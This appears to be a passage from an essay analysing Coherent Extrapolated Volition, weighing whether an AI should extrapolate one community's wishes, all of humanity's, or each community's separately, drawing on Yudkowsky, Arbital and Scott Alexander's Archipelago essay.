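Builders who openly made an AI for Icelanders could reply that they never claimed to ask about humanity. But if they had picked Iceland because its people's extrapolated volitions cohere, they would still have searched through far more options than he allows. He calls flipping through even sixteen a sign of incompetence, and there are about 7,000 language communities to choose from.

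Searching many communities for the one that agrees most also makes the winner look more united than it is. Suppose there are 200 communities, the true majority on some question is 61% in each, and the AI's estimates are typically off by three percentage points. The highest estimate would be about 69%, even though that community agrees no more than the others. Arbital similarly warns that if you try a dozen definitions of CEV, the one that finally passes is probably the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

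The builders could use their own community instead of searching for one. That would keep them within the limit on tries, but it would give only their own people a say, and Yudkowsky thinks programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He objects even to builders choosing wise and kind people by their own criteria, which he calls "taking over the world by proxy".

Basing the extrapolation on one community would also make the outside check harder. The Last Judge can only approve the result or stop the AI, so the check works only if the judge notices that something is wrong. The Greeks in Arbital's example might reject a good result because nobody in it dies gloriously, or approve a terrible one because it was full of battles. A judge from the same community would probably miss the errors its members share, so an AI built for Iceland would do better with a judge from elsewhere, such as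 Tamil Nadu.

A small group might be more useful for checking an answer than for producing one. In Arbital's safeguard, the people who contributed to the project can reject the result of extrapolating everyone. The AI then extrapolates all of humanity again, leaving out any part of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore others if it had unchecked power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

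A community could do the same job, since its members would need to agree only that a result was too horrible to allow. But giving every community this power would risk blocking good results. If each of 200 communities had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a good result by mistake, the chance that at least one would reject it is about 87%.

### When wishes do not cohere

The case for a smaller base is stronger if disagreement would ruin the result. Disagreement usually wouldn't ruin it under either the 2004 proposal or Arbital's restatement. The AI would keep people from being turned into paperclips but leave them to choose their own pizza toppings, where disagreement does little harm because people can eat different pizzas.

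A community can often act without an AI's help on wishes that its members share but the rest of humanity might not. Icelanders, for example, can teach their children in Icelandic without a superintelligence, provided nobody stops them. An AI that acted only on humanity's common wishes would leave them free to do so. They would lose something only if their shared wish needed the AI's help, for example if Icelandic were dying out and only the AI could save it.

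The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

This reduces what a community's extra agreement could achieve. Suppose an AI needs 65% support to prevent an outcome and 90% to bring one about. If humanity is evenly split on a religious question, the larger side in a typical community might be about 67%, going by the surveys. That would be just enough for the community to block an outcome, but far too little to direct the AI towards a particular future.

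Inaction is harder to defend when it favours one side. Yudkowsky describes ageing as a background rule of the present world that he would like to reverse. If half of humanity wanted to abolish ageing and the other half strongly opposed doing so, an AI that stayed out of the dispute would let everyone go on ageing. It could instead let each person decide, but some opponents might object to living in a society where other people never die. A commenter on Arbital's page makes a similar point about wealth, arguing that people could justifiably object whether a new dictator of the world divided everything equally or did nothing.

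A smaller base wouldn't necessarily help here. Indians extrapolated alone might agree that Kashmir belongs to India, and Pakistanis extrapolated alone might agree that it belongs to Pakistan. An AI that counted only one of these peoples would find coherence and act on it, even though the dispute would still exist.

Sometimes people who disagree would all prefer any decision to none. In another of Arbital's examples, two people want juice and you can bring only one kind. Arbital recommends bringing a kind both like or, failing that, flipping a coin between kinds that one person likes and the other doesn't mind. It similarly recommends giving starving people pizza with toppings they currently like, even if humanity could never agree on the best toppings.

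Coin flips become dangerous as the stakes rise. A note added to Arbital in 2023 discusses an objection by Thomas Cederborg to one way of bargaining between people with different values. In that scheme, if the bargaining fails, one person chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose 99% of people would create a future worth +1 to everyone else, and 1% sincerely want a hell worth −100 to everyone else. On average the random choice is worth

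$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

to the rest. They would do better to give the 1% the entire future in return for a promise to do no harm, which is worth 0. If the alternative to a bargain is that the AI does nothing, the 1% have no such hold over them. Yudkowsky accepts Cederborg's objection. For CEV, doing nothing is therefore a much safer default than choosing a winner by lot, even if it is sometimes unfair.

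In 2004, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to fail visibly and safely if humanity's volition was too chaotic to extrapolate. It should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Arbital treats complete incoherence as suspicious, because an AI that can't find even a common wish to avoid becoming paperclips has probably used a silly definition of volition.

Failing safely could still end badly if someone else then built a careless AI. Yudkowsky thinks it might be better to keep trying, even if people complained of gerrymandering, than to let humanity perish. His suggestions for a second attempt include an idealised generic human and an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse, unusually nice people. He does not suggest a nation or a religion, though a community might at least be easier to model than an imaginary civilisation.

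### One extrapolation for each community

An AI could also extrapolate each community's volition separately and carry out the result for that community's members. A commenter on *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* proposes doing this "Archipelago-style". The name comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), in which a wizard reveals unknown islands and gives a ship to any like-minded group that wants to found a colony. Conservatives and socialists, for example, can each live under rules that suit them.

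This would seem to use all the agreement that communities have without leaving anybody out. One participant in the discussion objects that it would fix the arrangement "beyond any hope of revocation", even if people later learned something that made them flee from it in horror. The proposer answers that the same is true of any design, because builders never have all the relevant knowledge and still have to choose something.

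That answer is fair, but starting with all of humanity is easier to undo than starting with separate communities. If all of humanity's extrapolated volitions cohered on separate communities, a species-wide CEV could create them. Separate communities could reunite only if they all agreed, and one that was benefiting from the separation could refuse. Yudkowsky gives the same reason for not starting with individuals. But humanity might not cohere on any arrangement, and then a species-wide CEV couldn't create separate communities either.

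Communities also interfere with each other. Alexander's wizard soon needs a common government, which bans war between islands, stops some islands from warming the climate for the rest, and prevents any island from broadcasting to another that doesn't want to listen. Agreement within a community makes such disputes harder to settle, for example when everyone on one island wants to burn coal.

The proposer tried to deal with this in a more detailed scheme, which would give every group a share of the AI's resources. When two groups' wishes conflict, the AI must follow the moral rules they would want if it extrapolated them as one group. A conflict over Kashmir would require extrapolating at least Indians and Pakistanis together, and one over the climate would require extrapolating nearly everyone, which is close to Yudkowsky's original proposal.

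The scheme therefore relies on wider coherence where it is hardest to find. Indians and Pakistanis might never agree on who should have Kashmir, though they might agree on a fair way to decide, such as a vote of its inhabitants or a neutral court. If they didn't agree on that either, the AI would have no rule to follow, and extrapolating each community separately would have led back to the problem it was meant to avoid.

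Even a community of volunteers would not stay united for long. Alexander imagines conservative Christians who start a community on their own island and are very happy there, until one couple's daughter grows up to be an atheist and a lesbian. The government shared by all the islands gives her a free ticket to another island and punishes anyone who tries to stop her. It also enforces laws on raising children and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities, because children can't choose to move to places they don't know about.

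Some of the islanders would presumably hate these rules. In Alexander's story, the wizard imposes them without needing anyone's agreement. An AI that took its rules from people's volitions would have to find support for them somewhere, and the founders of the daughter's island might almost unanimously oppose letting her leave.
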